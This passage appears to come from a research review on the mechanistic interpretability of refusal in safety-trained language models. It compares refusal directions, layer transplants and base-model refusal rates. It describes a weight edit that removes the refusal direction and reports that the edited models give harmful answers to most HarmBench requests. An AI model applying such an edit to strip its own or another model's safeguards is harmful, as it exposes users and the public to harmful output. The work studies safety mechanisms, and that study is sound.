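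The formula becomes unreliable when changes are large enough to interact, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. Layer A's change strengthens the chatty coordinate, and layer B's change copies that coordinate into the refusal coordinate. Together they raise the refusal reading from 0 to 6. Adding only layer A's change to the base model raises the reading by 0, because layer B does not yet respond to it, and adding only layer B's change raises it by 1. Removing only layer A's change from the aligned model lowers the reading by 5, and removing only layer B's lowers it by 6. The first method gives a total of 1 and the second gives 11, and neither is close to 6. Copying single layers into a base model can miss changes that work together, while removing them from an aligned model can count the same effect twice.

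### Models measured by more than one method

The table combines the layers that Arditi and colleagues selected, the bands that Li and colleagues found by scaling, and the layers that Zhao, Li and colleagues found by removal. Layers are numbered from 0, and percentages are relative depths.

| Model | Layers in the model | Refusal direction selected at | Scaling band | Layers found by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
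| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 14 (44%) | 6–14 (19–44%) | 4–6 (13–19%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 12 (38%) | 6–12 (19–38%) | Not tested |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 10 (56%) | 6–11 (33–61%) | Not tested |

The selected layer is the last one in the band for both Llama models and the second-to-last for Gemma. The direction comes from the vector entering that layer, so eight of the band's nine layers in Llama-2, six of seven in Llama-3 and four of six in Gemma could have helped to build it. The layers found by removal in Llama-2 also come before the selected layer's input. One would expect this order if the weights in the band build the signal.

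However, almost any result of the scaling search would have looked like a match. Li and colleagues tried only five upper limits for each model, all from the region where the angle gap between harmful and harmless requests levels off. The selected direction falls inside the tested range in all three models. Choosing one of the five limits at random for each model would give a result within one layer of the direction in all three about one time in five.

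The direction is probably linked more closely to the angle gap, since both depend on how far apart the activations for the two kinds of request are. Once the gap has levelled off, the difference between the average activations is large, and many layers remain that can turn it into a refusal. An effective direction is therefore likely to be found there, whichever weights produced the difference. The replication by Li, Su and colleagues, which tried a wider range of upper limits, also found peaks far from the selected directions.

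In Llama-2, the direction also seems to account for only part of refusal. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models so that no layer could write along the refusal direction, then tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama-2-7b-chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). Llama-2 apparently has another way to avoid harmful answers when the system prompt includes such an instruction, and the layer of the selected direction doesn't show where that is.

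The transplants by Zong and colleagues provide evidence about changed weights, but in other pairs of models. Their greedy searches always chose layers 8 to 11 first. In the Llama pair, this block ends just before layer 12, where the direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was most effective. This result makes it more plausible that changed weights at this depth matter, but it doesn't replicate the match in the table. The Llama pair comes from a later version of Llama, the block transferred very little refusal in it, and Zong and colleagues didn't measure a refusal direction in either pair.

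### How to test weight changes against the direction

Zong and colleagues say their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored, but not how the model uses it. They plan to combine transplantation with methods that examine activations. The simplest such test would be to project each layer's safety delta onto the refusal direction.

In a Llama-type layer, only two of the seven weight matrices write to the residual stream: the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP. If ΔW is the safety delta of one of these and x is its input, then

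change in what the matrix writes along the direction = r̂ᵀ ΔW x

The weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used to disable refusal relies on the same kind of projection. They replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, with

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The edit removes everything the matrix would have written along the direction r̂. It changes all the layers together, so the result shows that the direction matters but not which layers write it. Applying the edit only to the safety delta, one layer at a time, would be more informative, because it would leave the pretrained weights alone and remove only what safety training had added along r̂.

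The projection ignores changes in the other five matrices, which can alter x, and misses changes that affect refusal through later layers. Transplanting one layer into the base model would capture both. Researchers could then calculate what share of the difference between the average readings for harmful and harmless requests the transplant restores, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues do with an instruction direction. All readings would need to come from the same layer and token position.

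For refusal, researchers would also need to count actual refusals, because a layer could restore the signal without making the model refuse. Reversing the experiment by copying base layers into the aligned model would help detect layers that only work together. Both models would need the same template, since Nakamura's measurements show how much the template alone changes the activations.

This test could distinguish between three accounts of how safety training produces refusal:

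| Account | D in the base model | Expected result of the transplants |
|---|---|---|
| The same middle layers build and carry the signal | Small | Copying middle layers restores most of D |
| Early weights build the signal, and middle layers show it | Small | Copying early layers restores most of D |
| The direction already exists, and training connects it to refusal | Large | Copying layers changes refusals much more than D |

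The two closest existing results don't settle whether the layers where refusal is read match those where the weights change. Jain and colleagues studied a safety delta only in the last layers of a small transformer. Nakamura compared the refusal direction with shifts in activations, which can't be assigned to the weights of any one layer.

### Refusal directions in base models

The third account depends on what a model contains before safety training. To investigate this, Arditi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a chat model's refusal direction and the matching base model's activations at every layer, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

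In all four pairs of models they report, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones in the base model, much as in the chat model. They conclude that safety training repurposes a direction that pretraining has already produced, rather than creating it.

This result can be true alongside Li and colleagues' finding that harmless pairs and mixed pairs have nearly the same cosine similarity in base models, although the two seem to conflict. A clear difference along one direction may hardly change the angle between whole vectors. The same reasoning applies to the classifiers that succeed in base models.

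Token position may partly explain why aligned models have a large angle gap when base models express the direction about as strongly. Arditi and colleagues measured the similarity at a newline they added to each request, whereas Li and colleagues looked at the end of the template, where the reply begins. In aligned models, Zhao, Huang and colleagues linked the end of the request mainly to harmfulness and the end of the template mainly to refusal. The base model may therefore represent harm at the end of the request without carrying that signal to the position where it would affect the reply.

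If so, the similarity in base models shows that they represent something like harm, not that they are prepared to refuse. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking how the answers change.

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues found that base models refuse quite often without any safety training when requests are formatted as a conversation. They refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat models. The researchers then used a refusal direction from the chat model's activations to change the base model's activations, and could both make the base model refuse and stop it from refusing. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, they concluded that chat training reinforces a mechanism the base model already has.

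This is better evidence than the cosines because the direction changed what the base model did. It also shows that the later layers of a base model can already turn the signal into a refusal, at least when the signal is strong enough. Safety training may not have needed to teach them this in these two models. It could have increased refusals mainly by strengthening the signal that harmful requests produce. In that case, the important weight changes would be before the layer where refusal is read.

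The result may not apply to all base models. LLaMA 1 7B gave contrary evidence, and its training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Newer training data can contain ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so newer base models may have learned refusal from a safety-trained model. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers acknowledges that less is known about the training data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5.

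The same comment describes a test of Pythia 12B, which was also trained on text older than ChatGPT (the Pile). The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt template only marked the user's and assistant's turns. It refused 100% when the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these were "incompetent refusals" and the model often wrote nonsense.

The weights were the same in both cases, so the prompt alone raised the refusal rate by 87 percentage points. A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of the ability to refuse is missing from its weights. Safety training may partly make the model act as a careful assistant without a prompt that describes one.

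### Which account fits best?

Zhao, Li and colleagues provide some support for the account in which early weights build the signal and it becomes visible in the middle layers. They edited each of 50 jailbreak prompts into a plain harmful request and a benign request, changing as little as possible. Up to layer 10, the activations for all three kinds of prompt were very similar. From layer 11 onwards, the activations for benign requests differed sharply from those for the other two kinds. Because the benign requests were edited versions of the harmful ones, differences in length or style are less likely to explain this result than they would be in a comparison of unrelated prompts.

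The layers whose removal most often broke refusal in Llama-2 were 4 to 6, several layers before this difference appears. Early layers might therefore contribute something essential that becomes prominent only in later layers, though the paper doesn't specify which model the similarity test used.

But whatever the early layers contribute probably comes from pretraining, since Zhou and colleagues' classifiers also worked within a few layers in base models. Zong and colleagues' transplants also give little sign of important changes in the early layers, because copying the first five layers transferred few refusals. Small changes there could still matter in combination with changes in later layers.

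The account in which the same middle layers build and carry the signal fits the table best. The transplants partly support it, because the middle layers alone transferred only a small part of the refusals.

The transplants of half a network are better evidence on the third account, because they fix the signal at the midpoint. When Zong and colleagues copied only layers 14 to 27 of RealSafe, layers 0 to 13 kept their base weights. For a given prompt, the vector entering layer 14, and any refusal direction read from it, was therefore the same as in the base model. The hybrid still refused 44 of the 100 prompts, although the base model had answered all 100 during filtering. The later layers had learned either to act on a signal that was already there or to build one themselves. In both cases, the weight changes responsible were in the second half of the network.

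In the Llama models, copying the second half of the layers into the base model transferred almost no refusal, including when Li and colleagues copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The later layers must therefore depend on something that the base model's first half does not produce.

This rules out a simple version of the third account for Llama-3, in which the base model already has the full signal at layer 12 and safety training only teaches the second half to act on it. The missing step could be in layers 12 to 15, which kept their base weights in the hybrid, or earlier, if the base model's signal is too weak or doesn't reach the end of the prompt. Copying layers 12 to 31 instead would help show which. The missing step would be in layers 12 to 15 if the model then refused, but if it still answered, changes before layer 12 would be necessary, as the match between the selected direction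 and the scaling band suggests.

RealSafe's base model has yet to be measured at layer 14. If harmful and harmless prompts already differ there along a direction that triggers refusal in the hybrid, training has mainly connected an existing signal to the reply. If they don't, the later layers must build that signal, and a search for the refusal direction in the middle of the network would cover layers before the signal forms.
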